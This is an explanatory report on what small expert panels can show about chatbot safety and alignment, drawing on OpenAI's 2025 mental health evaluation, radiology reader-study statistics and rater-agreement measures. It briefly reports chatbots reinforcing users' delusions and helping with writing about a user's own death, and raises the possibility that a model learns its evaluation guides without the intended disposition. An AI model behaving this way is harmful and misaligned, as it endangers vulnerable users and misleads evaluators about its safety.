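# What small panels of domain experts can and cannot establish about model alignment

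## What an expert panel study is and what it is asked to show

An expert panel study tests an AI model by having a small group of domain specialists, the *expert panel*, rate its output. Three psychiatrists might grade a chatbot's replies to people in distress, or ten radiologists might read scans with and without a program's suggestions. Developers use such studies where good behaviour is a matter of professional judgment and no answer key exists. The method is related to an older one in radiology, the *reader study*, in which several specialists (the readers) each judge a set of cases. A *case* is one item to judge, such as a scan, a model's answer or a whole conversation.

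Companies and researchers cite panel results to support *safety claims*, which are statements, offered with evidence, that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many of these claims rest on a broader claim about *alignment*, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend across the situations it meets. The broader claim is hard to support mainly because a panel rates what a model did in a few hundred selected cases, while alignment also covers situations that nobody selected.

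### OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a useful example because it reports both expert ratings and automated tests. The company had updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal answers to sample prompts, some analysed or rated the model's answers, and some gave general advice. OpenAI did not publish how many rated answers.

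Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI also ran an *automated evaluation*, a test in which software generates or grades many model outputs. It covered more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

| Area | Experts: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated tests: new GPT-5 compliant | Automated tests: earlier GPT-5 compliant |
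|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n=677) | 92% | 27% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n=630) | 91% | 77% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (n=507) | 97% | 50% |

The table's two columns of improvement cannot be compared directly because they start from different models. The experts compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released on 15 August. In the first row, the experts found a 39% fall in non-compliant answers, and the automated tests found a fall of almost nine tenths, from 73% to 8%. This difference does not show that the automated tests were far more lenient than the clinicians. Comparing the two improvements would require knowing how GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 perform on the same conversations, which OpenAI did not publish. Having the experts rate the August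 model too, or running the automated tests on GPT-4o, would have made the comparison possible.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. If a model is tested on cases chosen because it gets them wrong, its score will be low and almost any change will look like progress. The 27% therefore measures performance on a collection of hard cases and is weak evidence of how the August model treated the average distressed user.

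The experts' percentages are relative, and OpenAI gave no absolute figures. A 39% decrease could mean a fall from 80 bad answers in a hundred to 49, or from 10 to 6, and the first model would be much riskier for someone with psychosis. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so it appears that n counts single responses and that each model supplied only some of them. The experts agreed on their verdict on a response only 71–77% of the time.

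The addendum describes the grader in the automated tests as a language model that checks whether an answer contains anything OpenAI's policies disallow. A language model that grades another model's outputs is called an *LLM judge*. It can grade thousands of answers in the time a psychiatrist takes to read a handful, but it makes errors of its own.

### The parts of a reader study

Expert panel studies in every field follow the same steps in roughly the same order, and each step involves a choice that can change the result.

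An expert panel study begins with a sample of cases. Radiologists usually draw scans from hospital archives, but researchers who study chatbots often have to write their own cases. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly type, covering the five groups of symptoms in a standard clinical interview. For each statement, they also wrote a control prompt of similar length and structure without the psychotic content. Without these controls, a poor rating could simply mean that the chatbot answers everything poorly.

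Researchers then recruit experts in ways that range from a standing network like OpenAI's to an open call. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) recruited board-certified psychiatrists who responded to flyers emailed to academic psychiatry departments.

The experts need a *rubric*, the written criteria and scale that all raters apply. The psychiatrists who answered the flyers rated accuracy, completeness and safety on a three-point scale (disagree, unsure, agree). Shen's clinicians gave one mark for appropriateness, from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate). *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, used a 47-item rubric that separates recognising a risk from asking the person about it. A long rubric shows where a model went wrong, but an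 answer can satisfy every item and still be one that no good clinician would give. A short rubric is quicker to use and leaves more to the expert's judgement.

The organisers then decide how many experts rate each case and what else the experts see with it, such as the model's name. In a *fully crossed design*, every expert rates every case under every condition. This allows the experts to be compared directly but takes the most expert time. Many studies collect only some of these ratings. In K-Bench, six clinicians rated 151 conversations between them, with at least three ratings per conversation.

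Several ratings of one case then have to be combined into a single result, and the method, which can change that result, gets less attention than it should. Vowels and colleagues took the most common rating for each item, and the principal investigator and a research associate reviewed ties and discrepancies. Shen and colleagues had two main raters and, as the study's published data show, took the median of their marks, rounded down. A 0 and a 1 counted as 0, and a 1 and a 2 counted as 1. Rounding down resolved every one-step disagreement in ChatGPT's favour, which makes the remaining failures harder to dismiss.

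Last, the researchers compare the combined ratings with those for another model, as in OpenAI's study, or for a set of control prompts. In radiology, they usually compare the ratings with a *reference standard*, which is whatever a study treats as the right answer.

### Where the right answer comes from

Reference standards vary widely in how independent they are of the experts' own opinions. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies of AI in cancer imaging. One study relied on a single senior radiologist, twelve used the consensus of a group, and others used the diagnosis doctors had made at the time or histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope.

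One study in the review shows why the choice of reference standard matters. Its test set held 48 normal scans and 52 scans of patients with oesophageal cancer. Every radiologist at the hospital had at first missed the cancer in those 52 scans, and pathology later confirmed it. If the researchers had used the radiologists' consensus as the reference standard, those 52 patients would have been labelled healthy, and correct detections of their cancers would have been counted as false alarms.

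Studies of how models reply to suicidal users usually take expert consensus as the reference standard, because no objective test can show whether a reply was good. The nearest equivalent would be to find out what happened to the user afterwards, but studies that use invented prompts have no user to follow. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), ten language models and 108 early-career clinicians assessed three simulated psychiatric interviews on 100 items each, and researchers scored their answers against an expert panel's. The two best models reached an accuracy of 0.72, which placed them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the panel, which is reasonable to measure, but if the panel members share a blind spot, models and clinicians with the same blind spot will score well.

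The experts also do a different job in the two fields. Most imaging studies test the experts themselves, by measuring whether radiologists find more cancers with the software than without it and checking their answers against biopsies. In a panel study of a chatbot, the experts' judgments are the measurement, and often there is nothing outside the panel to check them against. An expert's error that an imaging study would reveal can therefore be mistaken for a property of the model.

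### What is typical in imaging

Radiology has run studies of this kind for longer, so its practice is a fair guide to what a competent one looks like. Across the 34 studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues, the medians were 5.5 readers and 159.5 images. The middle half of the studies had between 4 and 10 readers and between about 68 and 303 images. In six studies, each radiologist saw only part of the image set.

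On average, 49.3% of the cases had cancer. Test sets like these, with far more positive or difficult cases than real use contains, are called *enriched samples*. Studies use them because a random draw of 160 scans from a screening programme might include one or two cancers, or none, which is too few to measure how well readers find them. But Zhao and colleagues point out that readers who know that cancers are common in the set may decide differently from how they would in a clinic.

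The reviewers also checked each study for bias with QUADAS-C, a standard tool for judging comparisons between diagnostic tests. They had concerns about 17 of the 34 studies, rating 13 as "some concern" and four as "high". Most of these concerns were about the order of reading. Radiologists often judged an image alone and then again with the AI's output, so memory of the first reading could help the second, even when the readings were weeks apart.

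The review pooled results from 23 of the studies. Readers caught 79% of cancers with AI help and 67% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of cancer-free cases with it and 82% without it. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall difference as not statistically significant, given how much the studies varied in cancers, scanners, readers and thresholds. Half of the field's studies raised concerns, even though it often has tissue samples to settle who was right. There is little reason to expect panels that rate chatbots, which have a shorter history and no tissue samples, to do better by default.

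### Clinician evaluations since October 2025

Several groups published work with clinicians in 2026, but none of the studies described here repeats OpenAI's comparison. Shen and colleagues came closest. They gave their 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated all 474 answers without knowing which version had produced each one. For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high on a psychotic prompt as on a control prompt. They were 14 times as high for GPT-4o and 9 times as high for GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users at the time.

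The researchers collected the answers on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before OpenAI released the updated GPT-5, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the gains in the October post. It provides only weak evidence for the missing comparison between GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5. The 95% confidence intervals, about 6 to 37 for GPT-4o and about 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto, overlap so much that either could be the better model. GPT-5 Auto may also differ from the version that OpenAI's software graded. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that new versions arrive too fast for peer-reviewed work to describe the current product.

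Experts have a different role in OpenAI's later reports. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. The gains in that post, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, come from internal evaluations, and OpenAI reported no clinician ratings alongside them. In September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public test it had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

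K-Bench, from the same month, used six clinicians' consensus on 151 conversations as the reference standard for an LLM judge, which matched it on 94.2% of the items compared. The judge then scored 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 scripted patients each, for a total of 25,000 conversations. Any quirk in how the six clinicians understood the rubric may therefore have affected the public ranking.

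Some panels are larger. For *CounselBench* (2026), 100 mental health professionals helped build a test of answers to patients' questions, which includes 2,000 expert evaluations. That is far more experts than in the typical imaging study, though the number of ratings is close to OpenAI's.

### Five kinds of claim

People draw very different kinds of conclusions from expert panel studies, and a panel that gives ample support for one conclusion can be nearly useless for another. It helps to sort the conclusions by what people are claiming about the model.

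The most modest claim a panel study can make is an *existence claim*: the model fails in this way at least sometimes. One case is enough if the experts judged it correctly and a real user could plausibly have written the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested only 79 prompts, but that was enough to show that ChatGPT sometimes gave inappropriate answers to psychotic statements. A critic could still dispute the prompts or the ratings.

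OpenAI's 39% figure is a *comparison claim*, a claim that one model does better than another. It requires testing both models on the same or equivalent cases under the same rubric. The comparison can hold on those cases even if they don't resemble everyday use, but it may not hold elsewhere, since a model can improve on the hard conversations its developer collected and get worse on ordinary ones. With few experts and few cases, a difference between two models may also be due to chance in which experts rated which cases.

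A *rate claim* puts a number on how often failures happen, so it needs a denominator. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (Transluce, 2026) reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and used LLM judges to score them. The percentages describe its 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult edge cases, rather than people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the same caution about its own tests. For real traffic, it estimated that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80% since August, but it did not give the resulting rate. That rate matters because even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people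 based on the 800 million weekly users that Shen and colleagues cite.

Developers and regulators would most like an *absence claim*, which says that a model does not behave in a particular way. Transluce came close to one when it found almost no instances of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. A study that finds no failures shows that failures are uncommon among cases like the ones it tested, and the more cases it tested, the rarer it can show them to be. With a few hundred ratings, a panel can easily miss a failure that reaches thousands of users.

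The most ambitious claim a panel study can be asked to support is a *disposition claim*, that the model tends to behave well for reasons that will still apply in situations nobody has tested. This is what people usually mean when they call a model aligned. Ratings are only indirect evidence for it, because a good answer can have more than one explanation. OpenAI, for example, wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, then used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. A high score could mean that the model has learned to look after people in distress, or that it has learned what the guides describe and will behave differently in situations they don't cover.

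Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed suicide in an obvious crisis, but would still help with a piece of creative writing when the details suggested that it was about the user's own death. It observed that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. A panel that rated only the obvious crises would have seen good answers and missed the problem.

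## How many experts and how many cases a study needs

If five experts each rate the same 200 answers, the study has 1,000 ratings but much less information than if 1,000 experts had each rated one answer. Each expert brings the same habits to every answer. If one of the five is unusually strict, 200 of the ratings will be too low, and asking that expert to rate another 200 answers won't correct the problem. Each answer is also rated five times, so one oddly worded prompt can affect five ratings.

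The *design effect* measures this loss. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that give in to users' false medical claims, used the formula to plan a human check of 480 items clustered under ten medical questions. With 48 items per question and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35, so the 480 ratings carry about as much information as 143 independent ones.

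A panel has much larger clusters. Suppose that two ratings by the same expert also have a correlation of 0.05. If five experts give 200 ratings each, the design effect is 10.95, and the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Doubling the number of answers raises that to only 95, and adding more can't raise it above 100. Ten experts who rated 100 answers each would also produce 1,000 ratings, but these would be equivalent to 168 independent ones. All these figures are too high, because they ignore the fact that several experts rate the same answer.

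This arithmetic applies to rate claims, such as "clinicians find 8% of the answers unsafe", where an expert's strictness directly affects the result. Comparison claims are easier to support. If the same experts rate both models, a strict expert marks both down, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that strictness. But experts can disagree about the change between models, with one finding the new model much better and another finding it slightly worse. Subtraction doesn't remove that disagreement, but radiology has a standard way of accounting for it.

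### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Radiologists who compare two kinds of scan often summarise each reader's performance as the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The reader scores every case for how likely it is to show disease. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of diseased cases the reader would catch against the share of healthy cases the reader would wrongly flag, at each cut-off for calling a case positive. The AUC is the probability that the reader scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A reader who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader has 1.

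In 1995 the statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed a model that splits each reader's AUC into parts. Researchers still use it to test AI tools, as in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*. For reader j under condition i (one of the two kinds of scan), the model is:

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + Tᵢ + Rⱼ + (TR)ᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

The same parts exist when clinicians rate two versions of a chatbot, with a different score in place of the AUC.

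| Term | Radiologists reading two kinds of scan | Clinicians rating two chatbot versions |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The overall average | The overall average |
| Tᵢ | How much better or worse one kind of scan is on average | How much better or worse one version is on average |
| Rⱼ | A radiologist's general skill | A clinician's general leniency |
| (TR)ᵢⱼ | How far a radiologist's gain from one kind of scan differs from colleagues' gains | How far a clinician's preference for one version differs from colleagues' preferences |
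| errorᵢⱼ | Chance in which patients are in the set, and the radiologist's own inconsistency | Chance in which prompts are in the set, and the clinician's own inconsistency |

T is the quantity the researchers want to know, and the three terms after it get in the way. The errors are not independent, because all the readers see the same cases. Three covariances describe how the errors move together:

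- Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors under the two conditions. A tumour that is hard to see on one kind of scan is often hard to see on the other.
- Cov2 is the covariance between two readers' errors under the same condition.
- Cov3 is the covariance between two readers' errors under different conditions.

In a fully crossed study with J readers, the difference between the two average scores then has this variance:

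(2/J) [Var(TR) + Var(error) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Var(R) is missing because a reader's general skill affects both conditions equally and cancels, as *Sample size estimation*, a chapter of Dev Chakraborty's online textbook on reader studies, explains. Cov1 is subtracted for a similar reason, and this is the statistical argument for having the same experts judge the same cases under both conditions. The last part of the formula covers chance effects that all the readers share. If the cases happen to favour one kind of scan, they do so for every reader, and adding readers cannot average that out. As the number of readers, J, grows, the variance approaches 2(Cov2 − Cov3), and only more cases will reduce it further.

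Adding cases also has a limit. Doubling the number of cases roughly halves Var(error) and all three covariances but does not change Var(TR), because a radiologist who truly gains less than others from a new kind of scan will still gain less after reading a thousand more. Even with unlimited cases, the variance is 2Var(TR)/J. A study therefore needs enough cases to average out the chance variation in them and enough experts to average out differences in how they respond to the change, and extra numbers of one cannot fully make up for too few of the other.

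### The Van Dyke example

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, quantify this using data that Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues collected in the early 1990s. Five radiologists each read both still and moving MRI images of all 114 patients, 45 of whom had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The average AUC was 0.941 for the still images and 0.897 for the moving ones.

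From these data, Hillis and Schartz estimated Var(TR) at 0.00020. Var(error) minus Cov1 comes to 0.00046, and Cov2 minus Cov3 to 0.00011. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.021 for the difference between the two kinds of scan. The standard error would fall to 0.011 with 1,000 patients instead of 114, and to 0.009 with unlimited patients. Most of the reduction is achieved by 1,000 patients, and the 0.009 that remains with unlimited patients is due to having only five radiologists.

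Hillis and Schartz then asked how large a new study would need to be to detect an AUC difference of 0.05. They wanted 80% *statistical power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and used the usual significance level of 5%.

| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings under both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
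| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

Once a panel has five readers, adding more reduces the number of cases needed but hardly changes the total hours of reading. With fewer than five, the total rises steeply. The same formulas give roughly 360 cases for four readers, or nearly 2,900 readings.

Three readers are too few because of a second problem with small panels. A study has to estimate how much readers vary in their response to the two conditions, and with three readers it has only three differences to estimate that from. The estimate is so unreliable that a difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors, instead of the usual two, to count as significant. Even with unlimited scans, a study with three radiologists would detect a real difference of 0.05 at most about 62% of the time.

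The imaging studies in Zhao and colleagues' review had medians of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. A study of that size would be slightly too small to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably if its readers varied as Van Dyke's did.

Studies can be far smaller when they look for larger differences, since detecting a difference half the size requires cutting the variance to about a quarter. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians*, which tested software for reading stroke scans, calculated that 10 readers and 54 cases would give 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.095. But the number of readers and cases doesn't depend only on the size of the difference. FRACT-AI, a study of whether AI helps front-line clinicians find fractures on X-rays, also aimed to detect a large difference, 10% in accuracy. Its statistical plan, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted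 image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, chose 18 readers and 500 images for 85% power. The plan took its variance estimates from a study of collapsed lungs, and estimates from another source could have led to a different design.

### Random and fixed readers

All the sample sizes in the table are for *random readers*, meaning that the radiologists are treated as a sample from a larger population of similar radiologists to whom the result should apply. Researchers can instead treat them as *fixed readers*, in which case the result applies only to the radiologists who took part. Var(TR) then drops out of the formula, because researchers no longer have to allow for how other radiologists might have responded.

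With five fixed readers, 126 cases are enough to detect the 0.05 difference, instead of 213. The study needs fewer cases only because its claim is narrower. The conclusion is now that these five radiologists do better, on average, with one kind of scan, which is less useful to a hospital that employs five other radiologists.

The choice between treating readers as random or fixed matters less with a larger panel. In a chapter that reworks the same data, Chakraborty uses ten readers and a slightly smaller difference, 0.044, and calculates that the study needs 163 cases if readers are random and 133 if they are fixed. Treating the cases as fixed and the readers as random takes 53 cases, but the conclusion would then apply to other radiologists only when they read those same 53 scans.

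Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, if the conclusions should apply to other readers and other cases. With fewer than four, they recommend a fixed-reader analysis, which can still be a useful first step. The minimum of four is a judgment about when a sample starts to look representative, not a result of the formula, and four psychiatrists who are friends from the same department are still a poor sample of psychiatrists. Hillis and Schartz also complain that published studies often don't state which population their conclusions cover.

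Studies of chatbots rarely discuss this distinction, though it also applies to them. By this advice, Shen and colleagues' two main raters are too few to represent clinicians in general. That doesn't weaken their existence claim, but it would weaken a claim about a small difference between two versions of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's evaluation, J is unknown, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the 39% improvement might change with a different group of clinicians.

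### Two model versions and the same clinicians

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has improved a chatbot's answers to people in distress. Five clinicians read the old and new versions' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which version wrote which answer. Each clinician scores a version by the share of its answers they find acceptable, so a difference of 0.05 is five percentage points.

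If the five clinicians' scores varied exactly as Van Dyke's AUCs did, the developer would need 213 prompts, or 2,130 ratings, for 80% power. With six clinicians it would need 170 prompts. With three, adding more prompts would not get it to 80% power. If the developer treated its five clinicians as fixed, it would need only 126 prompts, but it could conclude only that these five people preferred the update.

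Clinicians could easily vary more than the radiologists did. The radiologists' Var(TR) of 0.00020 means that the true differences of 95% of readers fall within a range about 0.08 wide. If the average gain were 0.05, nearly all radiologists would gain between 0.01 and 0.09, so they would disagree about the size of the improvement but rarely about its direction. With clinicians, if the update makes the chatbot ask directly about suicidal thoughts, one psychiatrist may see that as the main improvement and another may find the question abrupt in half the conversations. If the clinicians' range were twice as wide, Var(TR) would be four times as large, and the study would need at least eight clinicians however many prompts it used.

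*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much a small panel's results can depend on who is on it. Three annotators rated emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences. Differences between annotators explained 22.1% of the total variation in ratings, while differences between models explained 0.7%. With all three annotators, Gemma-3-27B came first. Leaving out one annotator put Claude-3-Haiku first, and leaving out another put Mistral-Large first and Claude-3-Haiku last. Emojis are a matter of taste, so this is probably close to a worst case, but readers who saw only the full panel's ranking could not have known how much it depended on individual annotators. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same limit for LLM judges, where adding more items cannot make up for judges favouring different systems.

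The developer should also have the same clinicians rate both versions. Hillis and Schartz compared the fully crossed design with one in which a separate group of readers handles each kind of scan. The design with separate groups needed 20 readers, ten per group, and 135 cases to match the power of the crossed design with eight readers and 134 cases. It needed more readers because differences in general skill don't cancel out when different people judge each condition.

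Panels would be easier to plan if researchers published their variance estimates, but Hillis and Schartz note that even imaging studies rarely do. A developer without such estimates can run a pilot with a few dozen prompts, though a pilot with three clinicians will give a poor estimate of Var(TR), which matters most for deciding how many clinicians to recruit.

### More raters or more items

Machine learning researchers have studied the closely related question of whether a study that can pay for a fixed number of ratings should collect many ratings of a few items or a few ratings of many items. Their answers seem to conflict.

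In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using five sets of human ratings. For every set, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and getting reliable results with the fewest ratings almost always required more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

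Those simulations drew the ratings for each item independently, as if new people had rated each one. Real raters judge many items and bring their habits to each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured what difference this makes. It used DICES, a rare dataset in which all 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations.

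The researchers resampled these ratings to create a human reference and two artificial models. Both models' answers came from the human ratings, but the researchers then randomly changed 30% of model B's, so a sound test should show that model A is better. In one version of the experiment, they drew a new group of raters for each conversation. In the other, they used the same group for every conversation, as a real panel study does.

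Accuracy here is how often a model's majority answer matches the human majority, and the p-value is how likely chance would be to produce such a difference if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the lowest p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with new raters each time and 0.045 with the same raters throughout, so an analysis that ignored who gave which rating would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. When the researchers changed only 20% of B's ratings, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings with new raters each time, but with the same raters it did not reach significance at any number of ratings they tried, up to 50,000.

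Keeping the same raters also often raised the number of raters needed per conversation. When the researchers compared the full spread of answers instead of the majority answer, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on two of the measures and stayed at 40 for accuracy.

DICES deliberately recruited its 123 raters from varied backgrounds, and they were not domain experts. Psychiatrists who share years of training may differ less from one another, so this result doesn't show that a clinical panel needs 40 members. But the reason for the higher p-values also applies to clinical panels, because clinicians have their own rating habits.

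Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, recommended nearly the opposite. They proved that, for a large enough budget, labeling as many items as possible once each is the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers, which are programs that sort items into two groups, such as safe and unsafe. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer, and a single label per item was consistently best.

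If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes each item about 1.32 times as informative about the difference between the classifiers. But for the same number of ratings, a study that collects three per item can cover only a third as many items. Each item would have to be about 1.73 times as informative (the square root of three) to make up for that, so the study loses more from having fewer items than it gains from better labels.

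Both results are correct on their own assumptions, and the assumptions differ in ways that matter for an expert panel.

Dorner and Hardt draw every rater independently from a large population. With 1,000 labels, up to 1,000 people contribute, and their personal leanings average out along with the rest of the noise. If a panel of five experts each label 200 different cases once, the study also covers 1,000 cases, but it has only five people's leanings to average.

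They also assume that each item has a correct answer, the one a majority of the whole population would give, and that each rater is more likely than not to give it. Pandita and colleagues' case for more raters is strongest when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty likewise favour more items for matching the majority and more raters for capturing the range of views. If four of ten psychiatrists think an answer is dangerous, a developer may well want to know that, and a single label cannot show it.

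Part of the conflict comes from differences between the simulations. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item. In Pandita and colleagues' experiments, each artificial model gives as many answers per item as there are human raters, so adding raters also makes the models' majority answers more stable. This added stability may account for some of the benefit they found from extra raters.

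Dorner and Hardt advise collecting single labels on more items. They assume that new items cost almost nothing until someone labels them, which is often true of chatbot prompts but not of scans that need a biopsy to settle the diagnosis. They say their advice also doesn't apply when the aim is a precise error rate instead of a ranking, or when raters' mistakes tend to favour the worse classifier. That last exception is worrying for language models. If a warm, fluent answer persuades most raters even when it is unsafe, collecting more single labels will make the wrong ranking more certain.

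The Obuchowski–Rockette model can accommodate much of what both sides recommend. A study can give each expert a separate set of cases, as long as the expert judges every case under both conditions. Chance differences in which cases were chosen then no longer affect all the experts at once, so the term with Cov2 and Cov3 disappears. On the Van Dyke estimates, eight readers would need only about 70 cases each instead of 134 shared ones, but the study would have to find some 570 different cases. With five readers the saving almost disappears, because five separate differences again give too poor an estimate of how much readers vary. Dorner and Hardt's advice to spread the labels over more items therefore helps only a panel that already has enough people.

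*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, found something similar. The systems' rankings usually stabilized with 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, adding more sentences eventually made the scores more precise but changed the rankings little.

For a clinical panel that compares two chatbots, a reasonable plan is to recruit at least five or six experts, have each of them rate both models' answers, and give them partly different prompts. Some prompts should go to everyone, because researchers can't measure how far the experts agree without shared cases. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start to check whether the task is clear and the raters are suitable.

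### When a small panel finds no significant difference

The original Van Dyke data illustrate how easily people can mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. The still images had an average AUC 0.044 higher than the moving ones, with a p-value of 0.0517, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.00036 to 0.088, so the data were compatible with no difference but also with a difference of 0.08, which some doctors would consider important.

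A non-significant result means the study has not ruled out a difference of zero. The confidence interval shows whether it has ruled out differences large enough to matter. Hillis and Schartz give the example of a researcher who considers any difference below 0.05 unimportant. If the interval had ended at 0.04, that researcher could have concluded that the two kinds of scan were practically equivalent and dropped plans for another study. Because it ended at 0.088, the question was still open. Hillis and Schartz recommend always reporting the interval and, citing Hoenig and Heisey, point out that calculating the study's power afterwards adds nothing to the interval.

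The low statistical power of small panels matters more for safety tests than for most product tests, because developers often want to show that nothing got worse. A developer that updates its chatbot's writing style may ask three clinicians to compare the old and new versions' answers to suicidal users, find no significant difference, and report that safety is unchanged. With only three clinicians, that result is likely even if the update did real harm. If a non-significant result counts as good news, developers also have a perverse incentive to recruit fewer experts, since that makes the result more likely.

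A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on researchers who claim that a new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and the test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least that much. They can claim non-inferiority only if the data rule this out, which in practice means that the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss must lie below the margin. A small or careless study usually fails the test because it produces a wide interval.

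In an example from Hillis and Schartz, the margin is 0.03 and the new test is truly better by 0.02. The study needs as many readers and cases as one designed to detect a difference of 0.05, because the distance between the true difference and the margin is also 0.05. Five readers would therefore need 213 cases. If the two tests are equally good, the distance shrinks to 0.03, and on the Van Dyke estimates five readers could not get much beyond 70% power with any number of cases. Showing that an update did no harm therefore takes a larger panel than showing that it brought a large improvement.

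Setting the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and no formula can make that decision. A drop of three percentage points in the share of acceptable answers might be tolerable for advice about sleep but not for replies to someone who has just described a suicide plan. The test also compares averages, so an update can pass even if it makes a few answers much worse. If three clinicians find no significant difference and the developer reports neither a margin nor a confidence interval, it remains unknown whether the update does harm.

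## When experts disagree

Sample size formulas treat differences between experts as noise that a large enough panel will average out. That is reasonable if the experts share one standard and apply it with small errors. But if they have different ideas of what a good answer is, a bigger panel gives a steadier average of those ideas without settling which is right. Agreement statistics measure how much experts differ, but finding out why takes other evidence.

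### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases on which two experts give the same rating. Two experts can agree often by luck, especially when one rating is much more common than the other. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert kept their own mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

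Suppose two clinicians each label the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or undesirable, and agree on 74 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Each clinician calls 50 answers undesirable | Each clinician calls 20 answers undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say undesirable | 37 | 7 |
| Only one says undesirable | 26 | 26 |
| Both say acceptable | 37 | 67 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 74% |
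| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

When each clinician objects to only 20 answers, they agree mainly because both accept most answers. They object to 7 of the same answers, when chance would produce an overlap of about 4. A developer deciding which answers to fix would get very different advice from each clinician. OpenAI's 71–77% agreement could mean moderate agreement or close to chance agreement, depending on how often its clinicians called an answer undesirable.

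Kappa becomes erratic when failures are very rare. If two clinicians each object to 2 answers in 100, kappa is 1 when they pick the same two, 0.49 when they share one, and slightly below zero when they share none. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study in which experts assessed synthetic counselling sessions, describes a chance-corrected statistic as unreliable for safety because unsafe sessions were so rare. It instead reports the percentage of sessions on which the experts agreed.

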